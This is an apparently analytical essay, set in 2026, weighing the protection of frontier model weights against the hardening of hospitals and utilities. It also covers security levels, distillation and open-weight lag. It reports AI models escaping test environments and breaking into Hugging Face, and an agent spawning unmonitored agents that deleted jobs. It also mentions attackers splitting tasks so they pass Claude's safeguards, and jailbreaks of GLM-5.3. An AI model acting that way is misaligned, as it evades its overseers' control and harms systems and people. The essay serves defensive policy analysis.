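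They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building resilience takes legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies, early warning systems and help for many organisations, and the US federal government is bad at organising all this. Restricting an AI company is simpler because the president can often do it alone, and more satisfying because the burden falls on the companies that created the risk.

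Events in the following months fit this account fairly well. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) concludes that the US government prioritized restricting models over helping critical infrastructure. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later. An executive order that month directed CISA to help infrastructure operators get security tools, but Aspen Digital still called for a catalogue of suitable AI tools and for training in how to use them.

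An extra dollar usually does more good in a neglected area, because nobody has done the easy work yet. But utilities are neglected because governments struggle to harden them even with funding, so a funder should expect some of the money to be wasted.

### Does the argument apply to theft?

Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions on which models companies may release and who may use them. Only some of their objections apply to preventing theft.

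Their concern about liberty mostly doesn't apply to securing AI developers. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A developer that limits which employees can copy its weights takes nothing away from the public. Compulsory security clearances or government-run data centres would be closer to what they oppose.

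Restrictions on use can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Aspen Digital reports that the safeguards on commercial frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Protecting weights from thieves does not cause this problem, because defenders can still use the model through the developer's service.

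Toner's point about ever more intrusive controls does not apply either. The companies with the newest and most capable models remain few, even as older capabilities spread, so guarding their weights targets the frontier, in her terms. She also says her view is not so different from that of people who mainly want to delay open releases, stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time.

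The objection about brittleness does apply. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists the theft of model weights among the shocks a resilient society should be able to withstand. That is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan rank resilience above long-term control over who has AI, but they do not rank hardening utilities above securing AI developers. By their argument, guarding model weights well gains time, which is useful only if someone uses it to harden the likely targets.

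### Defences that work whatever the attacker uses

Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework for choosing such defences. They divide the path from AI to harm into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Some measures, such as securing weights, change which capabilities exist or who has them. Measures later in the chain, which they call adaptation, take the spread of a capability as given and are meant to reduce the damage.

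Adaptation can mean avoiding, defending against or remedying a harmful use of AI. In the paper's example, terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to track down and prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and patch flaws. Remedies, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid, limit the consequences of a successful attack. A hospital's generator works equally well whether the power failed because of a storm or an attack using a stolen or open-weight model.

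Adaptation is also a continuing process in which society assesses the risks, chooses and implements responses, and checks whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this, so a single grant for new equipment would not be enough. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI and do not rank the two.

Some protection can be built into the equipment itself. Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, argues for this in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. Engineers would identify the functions that must not fail, work out how the system performs them, and redesign it so that a digital attack cannot cause the worst failures. In a town's water tank, for example, a mechanical float switch could cut off the pump when the tank is full, even if a hacked controller signalled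 the pump to keep running.

Steffenson contrasts a one-time investment of this kind with open-ended spending on monitoring and incident response. But The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* warns that a one-off improvement will fail against attackers whose abilities keep growing, so defenders must keep increasing their investment. Both can be right about different systems. Better hacking software does not weaken a float switch, though the switch prevents only one kind of accident. A hospital's records and scheduling have to stay connected and will need constant upkeep. The premise that hardening works against every attacker therefore holds best for physical safeguards and recovery plans, and less well for software defences, which a better-equipped attacker may get past.

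*AI as Normal Technology* argues that such defences would also help against an AI that had escaped human control. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) makes a similar case for limiting the tools that even a superintelligent system could use. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would be enough.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It warns that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and gives hospitals and water treatment plants as its first examples of what is at risk. The letter has requests for four groups:

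- Every organisation should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses. Where a patch would interrupt an essential service, it should use other protections and check that they work.
- Cybersecurity companies and their technology partners should keep testing defences against the latest AI, share information about threats, and give infrastructure operators hands-on help with AI tools.
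- Governments should coordinate their response to attacks, impose costs on attackers, and fund defence, "starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act". They should give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI and authorised testing.
- Frontier AI companies should provide access to their models, significant funding, training and practical support, especially to infrastructure operators with few resources. They should also make AI agents traceable and invest in finding, privately reporting and fixing flaws.

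The letter does not ask AI companies to protect their own model weights. Its closest request is that every organisation raise its security standards, which applies to AI developers too.

The letter calls for public money and defensive AI to go to essential services first. This ranks those services above other organisations that need help, but the letter never compares them with the AI developers' own security. The omission does not show that the signatories think model weights matter less, because the letter is an appeal for collective action, and developers can improve their own security without one.

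The signatories are mostly technology, security and finance companies, and include no hospital, water utility or power company. Many of them sell the kinds of products the letter recommends to operators. Axios noted that they made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. The letter is good evidence that the industry considers essential services exposed, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone will pay to protect them.

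### Thousands of operators and a short buffer

People who would secure AI developers first can reply that nobody could harden thousands of under-resourced operators before the buffer runs out. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon write that open-weight models have tended to trail the frontier by about eight months. Suppose a country has 20,000 utilities and hospitals, and 200 engineering teams that can each harden one a month. In eight months the teams would reach 1,600 operators, or 8 per cent. If better security at AI developers lengthened the buffer, the teams would reach another 200 operators in each extra month.

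Experience with Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations, suggests that repairs will be slow. According to Aspen Digital, by 22 May 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 serious flaws. It had reported about 530 of them to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Even after a patch exists, each utility has to test and install it.

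Ee and Kraprayoon explain that access to a better model doesn't solve this, because a hospital or utility also needs staff who can supervise the tool and fit it into daily operations without disrupting them. Building that ability takes time. These organisations struggle to hire security specialists, and vendors have little incentive to build products for a small, fragmented market. Many got by because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but AI is making attacks cheaper.

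Hendrycks and colleagues add that defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. They compare hardening infrastructure to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American attempt to build a nuclear missile shield, which never became impenetrable despite heavy spending. The comparison fits preventing break-ins better than recovering from them. One missile that gets through can destroy a city, but a water utility whose staff can run the pumps by hand may survive a successful break-in with little harm.

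Reaching only a small share of operators in time is also less discouraging if defenders choose them well. Ee and Kraprayoon propose improving the tools of cloud and security companies that already serve many customers, and sending engineers to work inside organisations that cannot hire their own. Mussington points out that Glasswing's launch partners included no small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives or regional hospitals. He proposes extending the programme to them through the federal agencies already responsible for each sector.

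Ee and Kraprayoon also come closest to ranking the targets. Among civilian systems, they would put "lifeline infrastructure" first. Their examples are energy, water, transport and communications, but not health care, although they count hospitals among the critical defenders that need help. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes might be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days, so a town's only water plant might deserve help before a much larger electricity company.

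## Whether AI developers can be protected from state attackers, and at what cost

The argument for securing AI developers before civilian infrastructure assumes that spending on developers' security would prevent thefts. Good ordinary security keeps out most criminals. But states could do much more with a stolen model than criminals could, and it isn't clear that any company can keep a determined state out, or do so while still developing models at a competitive pace.

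### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. Large outlets repeated the report without adding to it, including Hindustan Times in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). Faisal notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

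The rating came from two unnamed people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that it describes each company as a whole, so either company might guard its most capable unreleased model better than the rating suggests. Anthropic fairly objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems, but an outsider can overlook weaknesses as easily as defences. Faisal reports that Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

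Anthropic's own account is similar. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security, which an independent security blog summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers using new sequences of zero-days, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop these attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so their exclusion may partly explain why reviewers hesitated to give Anthropic the full level.

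The appendix lists ten controls, and a hypothetical theft shows how they work together. A hacker who tricks an engineer out of a password still lacks the engineer's physical security key and authorised laptop. Malware will not start on a machine that runs only approved programs. A stolen cloud login with broad powers expires within the hour and does not work from unapproved locations. Access to the weights requires a second person's approval. A cap on outgoing bandwidth slows the copying while monitoring software looks for unusual activity.

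All of this should defeat a capable criminal. But a state with enough zero-days can attack the software that enforces the rules, and an intelligence agency can try to recruit both the engineer and the colleague who approves the request. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot tell how complete those controls are.

Anthropic expects defending against state attackers to get harder. It keeps adding chips from cloud providers with varying security, which gives attackers more targets. Models are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as developers close easier routes, for instance by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

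RAND's scale has a related weakness, because it sorts attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, and AI can now do some of the work that required them. CBS News reported that only three researchers, helped by an Anthropic model, broke into OpenAI in September. If criminal groups can soon run operations that once needed an intelligence agency, a developer that doesn't improve its defences will be safe from fewer attackers.

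Developers' own models have also become a threat from inside. In the July incident that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models also compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards to test their hacking ability. At Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the deletions, and a thief who quietly copied a file would not have left that sign.

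### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review backed by many governments, had found no confirmed case as of December 2025, and the coverage of the December 2026 security reviews does not mention one.

The closest published incident at Anthropic involved unauthorized use of a model, rather than access to its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from general release. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and said nobody had reached any weights.

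The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The developer might not notice the copying, and a state that had a stolen model would want to keep it secret. If someone initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a theft has occurred, and that 80 per cent of thefts would stay secret, finding no public case should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent.

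AI companies act as if the threat is real. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The chief executive of Strider, a firm that tracks state-backed espionage, said spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

### What SL5 would require

In May 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a group working out how a developer could reach RAND's highest security level, published its SL5 Standard. The standard covers facilities, hardware, staff vetting, isolated enclaves for weights, and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which roughly matches RAND's 2024 estimate that the necessary measures might take about five years.

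As well as resisting hacking, an SL5 facility needs guards and strong barriers to stop intruders, and some way of containing the electrical emissions that spies could read. Designing a data centre this way is much easier than rebuilding one that is already full of chips.

A server contains parts from many suppliers, and a state could tamper with any part before delivery. The developer therefore has to know where the parts came from and inspect them. It also needs chips that keep the model's weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. RAND's 2024 report suggested going further by developing a device that holds the weights and responds to queries without releasing them. Banks already use similar devices to hold encryption keys.

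Staff vetting works best when few people need access. In Nevo's example of 50 employees with access, the chance of at least one leak was nearly two in three. If the company cut the number to 10 and vetted them well enough to be 99.5 per cent sure of each, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Real vetting is unlikely to be that precise, and a foreign agency may approach several employees at once, but giving fewer people access helps in either case.

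An isolated enclave is a separate network that contains the weights and the chips that run them. Researchers outside send in instructions and receive results through a narrow channel that the developer can inspect. They never handle the weights. An attacker who takes over a researcher's laptop can misuse the model but cannot simply download it.

The bandwidth limit slows a theft if the other measures fail. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a common speed inside data centres, a thief could copy a one-terabyte file of weights in about 13 minutes, probably before anyone had read the first alert. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days of continuous sending, which would give the defenders time to notice. A partial copy is of little use because a model needs nearly all its layers to work. The limit has to be physical, such as a connection that cannot carry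 data any faster, because an intruder who controls the network could switch off a limit set in software.

A connection limited to one megabit per second is enough for a research group but far too slow for a popular product. One token of plain text is about 32 bits, so the connection can carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 600 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A service with a million simultaneous conversations would need about 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief who could disguise stolen weights as ordinary answers and use 1 per cent of that traffic would have the whole terabyte of weights in six days.

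A developer could put a new model behind a strict bandwidth limit while only its own staff used it, but would have to loosen the limit when it released the model to the public. It could spread the service over many small enclaves, each with its own slow connection, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard. No network limit would stop someone from carrying out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive, so SL5 also depends on guards and searches.

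### What it would cost

Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale, government-owned sites is the closest thing to a price for SL5. Some of that would presumably pay for chips and buildings that a developer needs anyway. If a company were going to spend $30 billion on a data centre and SL5 added 10 per cent, the security would cost $3 billion. Nobody has built such a site, so the true percentage could easily be several times higher.

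Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what a smaller effort required. In April 2026 the company's security team began a company-wide programme that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating.

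Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. If the engineers each cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on this, their time cost about $19 million. That is small for a company of Anthropic's size, and the delayed research and products surely cost more. Even after this work, Anthropic's August report put state attackers out of scope.

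Slower research may be the largest drawback of going further. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) quotes Rosen as saying that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta adds that such measures could slow model development. Inside an isolated enclave, engineers could not install a new software package or connect an outside AI tool until someone had checked it. If isolation made a developer 20 per cent slower than a rival that had been equally fast, the developer would lose a month of its lead every five months.

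Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strict limits on access could shut out many foreign researchers. The limits could also hinder safety research, because researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, or at least detailed measurements taken from them. An enclave that made this work much harder would protect the model from theft, but the developer would understand the model less well.

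There is now one public example of a developer delaying a major training run partly for security. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. Because Anthropic gave two reasons, the delay does not show how long it would have waited for security alone.

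The six-week delay may also set developers back less than its length suggests. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A developer can probably accept a six-week pause before each new model, but working permanently under SL5 restrictions would be a much greater burden.

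Companies can move faster when they are alarmed. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), the two companies responded to the NSA's warning about encryption by bringing forward plans for new security to 2027 "from several years out" and restricting access to their cryptographic research. But that upgrade relies on existing encryption standards, while SL5 needs buildings and hardware that take years to design and construct. A company that waits for an alarming event will not have them in time.

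Some of the cost to a developer depends on whether its competitors have to pay for security too. Neuberger pointed out that developers' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks. The competitive pressure Nevo describes may be one reason. OpenAI has called on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would put American companies on an equal footing with each other, but not with foreign companies. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help, which they cannot buy elsewhere.

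### Could any developer keep out a determined state?

Pessimists can argue that a fast-growing company is unlikely to keep state attackers out if the CIA and FBI cannot. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching the networks of several US government agencies, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers used Artex, a tool that automates attacks with AI and lets hackers target several organisations at once, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

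States can also keep trying. Suppose a state launches 20 operations a year against one developer, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 33 per cent. To bring the yearly risk below 10 per cent, the developer would have to cut each operation's chance of success to about 0.5 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and defenders learn from catching them, but a defence that stops most attempts is clearly far from enough against a state.

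Hendrycks and colleagues share this pessimism. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replies that model weights are a good target for protection. The breaches at government agencies are a poor comparison in several respects, so they do not settle whether AI developers can be protected.

Model weights are unusually well suited to an enclave and a bandwidth limit. They are large and rarely change, nobody needs to read them, and the answers they produce are tiny by comparison. An agency's network, by contrast, has to let thousands of people read, copy and send information. Algorithmic insights have none of the advantages that weights do, so a developer could protect its weights from a state and still lose many of its methods.

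The reply is strongest for a new model that only the developer's staff can use. Once a company serves the model to millions of people from many data centres, it has to guard more copies and allow far more outgoing traffic. SL5 enclaves might therefore protect a model in the months before its release but much less afterwards. Those months could still matter a great deal, because the model is then furthest ahead of anything else an attacker could get.

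Partial protection is also useful. A developer that moved from SL3 to SL4 would stop most standard state operations, forcing states to use their best people and most valuable zero-days. Both are scarce, and a zero-day often stops working once defenders discover it. The most capable states might still get in, but fewer states could, and less often. The evidence more clearly supports paying for that improvement than promising that no state will ever succeed.

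### Would better security speed up the race?

Some people worry that effective security could make the world more dangerous. Developers have more to gain from building the best model first if rivals can't steal it, so every competitor has more reason to hurry. A state that had planned to steal a model may also decide to build its own.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the best model is worth $1 trillion to its developer if no one else has it and nothing if it is stolen, and that extra effort raises a developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If theft is 60 per cent likely, the extra effort is worth $40 billion. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the same effort is worth $90 billion.

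Aschenbrenner made the opposite argument in 2024. A developer that is well ahead has time to stop and test a dangerous model, and a theft takes that time away. If a developer has a ten-month lead, a 60 per cent chance of losing it to theft leaves an expected lead of four months, while a 10 per cent chance leaves nine. The thief may also be less careful than the developer.

Both arguments accept that security makes a lead more likely to last, but they differ over what the leader would do with it. Anthropic's postponed training run suggests that at least one developer will give up some time for safety, though six weeks is a small part of a nine-month lead. A legal duty to test models before using or releasing them would make a developer more likely to use its lead to be cautious.

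The racing objection seems the weaker of the two for American companies. Much of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic comes from each other and from Google. These companies compete by training better models rather than stealing each other's weights, so keeping out foreign spies would hardly change their reasons to hurry. The objection is stronger for governments. If China's leaders believed they could neither steal an American model nor catch up with it, they might spend far more on their own programme, or threaten to sabotage the American one, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do.

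## How much a theft adds when similar models spread by other routes

Even if a developer prevents every theft, attackers could still get a similar model in some other way. Preventing theft would then only delay them, perhaps by just a few weeks. If the delay were three years, it would provide almost all the benefit claimed in the multiplier argument. How long the delay would last is the most important question when deciding whether to secure AI developers or essential services first.

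Attackers can download an open-weight model that has become as capable as the stolen one, or use a closed model through a paid account. A rival company can distil a closed model, or learn the methods behind it, and then publish its own model. A model can also break out of its test environment without an attacker's help.

### Open-weight models

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by giving open and closed models the same tests and finding when the best closed model first reached the score that the best open model has now. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many kinds of test. Its *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to about eight points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

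The lag is longer for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Their figure, from October 2026, is the latest.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in July with Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats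 the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of networks. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, put the lag at 5.7 months.

These figures measure the lag from a closed model's release, but a thief might take the model earlier. If staff use a new model internally for three months before its release, someone who copies it on the first day is nine or ten months ahead of the open models rather than six or seven. Some lags are also longer than the average. *How far behind are open models* measures separately how long open models took to match each score that a closed model reached first, and one wait, which ended with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, lasted about ten months.

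Even a few months' lead can mean a large difference in ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length is the time a human expert would need. At that pace, if the best open model can reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour, a stolen model 6.5 months ahead can do tasks that take about 2.6 hours.

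The lag could have grown after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would match them. Open models were well short at the time. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32 per cent on a set of exploit-building tests, while the top American models averaged about 76 per cent.

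GLM-5.3 then closed much of the gap. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and found that it was strong at building complete working attacks on its own (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic had first announced this ability in Mythos Preview five months earlier.

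Anthropic sells a competing product and restricts its own best hacking models, so it has some interest in stressing the danger of an open rival. Other tests had more modest results. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's release also gives a date in early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 probably has the same kind of hacking ability as Mythos Preview, but less of it.

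Many attacks don't require a stolen frontier model. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this comparison for six Firefox releases. It produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A stolen frontier model might produce them faster or more cheaply, but criminals don't need one to attack people who update late, and power and water companies often update years late.

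An open-weight model also gives attackers nearly the same freedom as a stolen one, because its developer no longer controls it. Any remaining safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Open models are also cheap to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, though V4-Pro did not get as far. A gang attacking thousands of small targets might well choose a cheap open model over a better stolen one.

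### Distillation

A company that distils a rival's model gets a better model when the answers it trains on include the reasoning, because its model can then learn the steps as well as the final answer. Distillation does not require access to the original weights, so even an SL5 data centre would not prevent it.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide customers'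 details, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If an American developer blocked one channel, the Chinese companies' software switched to another.

Five billion tokens of output would cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $20 per million, whereas training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million. The buyer still has to pay to train its own model, but the agencies say distillation makes this much faster and cheaper.

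Sources disagree about how much the Chinese models owe to distillation. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. China's foreign ministry rejected a similar White House accusation in April as "slander", according to *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*. For GLM-5.3, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at building models and has worked on this line of them since 2021. Both explanations could be partly right.

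If American developers blocked distillation, the effect would depend on which side of this dispute is right. If the agencies are right, Chinese models would fall further behind, the open-weight lag would grow, and stealing weights would become more rewarding. If Z.ai owes its results mostly to its own skill, the lag would stay roughly the same. Blocking may not succeed in any case. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American government's plan would worry Chinese companies much.

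A distilled model may also be worse than the original. The White House said in April that such models perform comparably only "on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

A company can distill only a model it can query. Querying is easy once the model is on general sale, but nearly impossible while only the developer's staff or a few chosen partners have access, as was the case with Mythos Preview. Theft therefore adds most in the months before release, which is also when an isolated enclave protects a model best.

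### Leaked methods

A rival that learns how an American developer trains its models can build its own, and if the rival publishes the result, everyone has it. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about leaks through overheard phone calls and chats at parties. They thought that approaches through people, rather than hacking, were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

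GLM-5.3 suggests how much training methods alone can improve a model. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. It more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws, about two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai may have developed those methods itself, but a group that stole equally good ones could apply them to an open-weight model it already had, without paying for a main training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training methods because small teams can afford to use them.

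Stolen methods lose value as other people discover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an insight's shelf life can be anything from weeks to years. A thief without the resources to use a method could sell it to someone who has them.

A copy of a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. But even if a developer's enclave kept the weights perfectly secure, departing staff and careless conversation could still leak its methods, and the lag between frontier and open-weight models would then shrink.

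### Paid access and models that escape

Anyone with a credit card can use most closed models within minutes of their release. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, the attackers had Claude automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. They split the attack into smaller pieces, which presumably looked more innocent than the whole.

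Customers can do less with a model than thieves can, though. The tricks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed when Fasano and colleagues tried them on Claude with its safeguards on. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registration depends on reliable identity checks, and the proxies that Chinese companies use for distillation could work equally well for hackers. Paid access therefore lets attackers use the newest public models for work that can pass as legitimate, but the developer may catch them. An attacker who wants to run thousands of obviously hostile operations is better off with a stolen or open-weight model.

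Models can also escape their test environments, as OpenAI's did before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic and independent researchers had disclosed similar cases by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). An escaped agent can do damage on its own, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone else a capable model, because its weights usually stay on the developer's machines and the developer can switch it off. If an agent copied its weights to an outside computer, whoever controlled that computer could have a frontier model without stealing anything.

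Keeping human thieves out would not prevent this, because the model starts on the inside. But some of the same equipment would help, since a physical limit on outgoing data slows an AI agent as much as it slows a spy. The incidents are therefore an argument for parts of SL5 regardless of how likely theft is.

### Who would steal a model, and who would share it

The multiplier argument assumes that a stolen model reaches many attackers. That depends on the thief, and nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights, so there are no past cases to judge from.

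An intelligence agency has good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself. If criminals began using it, the developer would learn of the theft and warn likely targets, and some of the criminals might attack the agency's own country. If the agency did keep the model to itself, only one attacker would have a better tool. That could be very serious for the agency's targets, especially in a war, but most small hospitals and water companies would see no difference. A criminal group would be more likely to sell copies of the model, or to run it on its own servers and rent out access. An employee with a political motive might publish the weights.

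The thieves most likely to share a stolen model are mostly those least able to steal one. SL3 should stop criminal gangs, and outside reviewers place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. States can get past SL3 but have less reason to share. Insiders are an exception, because they already have access and might do anything with a copy. For a funder who cares mainly about widespread attacks on civilians, reaching a solid SL3 is very valuable because it protects against both gangs and employees. Going from SL3 to SL5 mostly stops thieves who would have kept the model to themselves.

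A state might still let a model spread. It could give the weights to a domestic AI company, which could query the model as much as it liked without an American developer blocking it, and publish the distilled model under its own name. Other thieves could also steal the copy from the state. The suspected breaches at the CIA and the FBI in December 2026 suggest that spy agencies don't keep all their secrets. Theft by a state therefore probably shortens the open-weight lag somewhat, but nobody can say by how much.

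### A toy model

Some invented numbers show how these considerations fit together. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability appears in a closed frontier model at month 0.

- Open-weight models match it after *L* months.
- A thief steals the closed model at month *s* with probability *p*, and shares it widely.
- Essential services finish hardening at month *H*, after which the ability can no longer hurt them.
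- Until then, they suffer harm *h* in every month that attackers have the ability.

Without a theft, attackers have the ability from month *L*, so services are at risk for *H* − *L* months. With a theft, the risk starts at month *s* and lasts *H* − *s* months. Stopping the theft therefore saves, on average:

*p* × *h* × [max(0, *H* − *s*) − max(0, *H* − *L*)]

The "max" terms keep the number of months from going below zero. The formula applies when the theft comes before open models catch up, since a later theft adds nothing.

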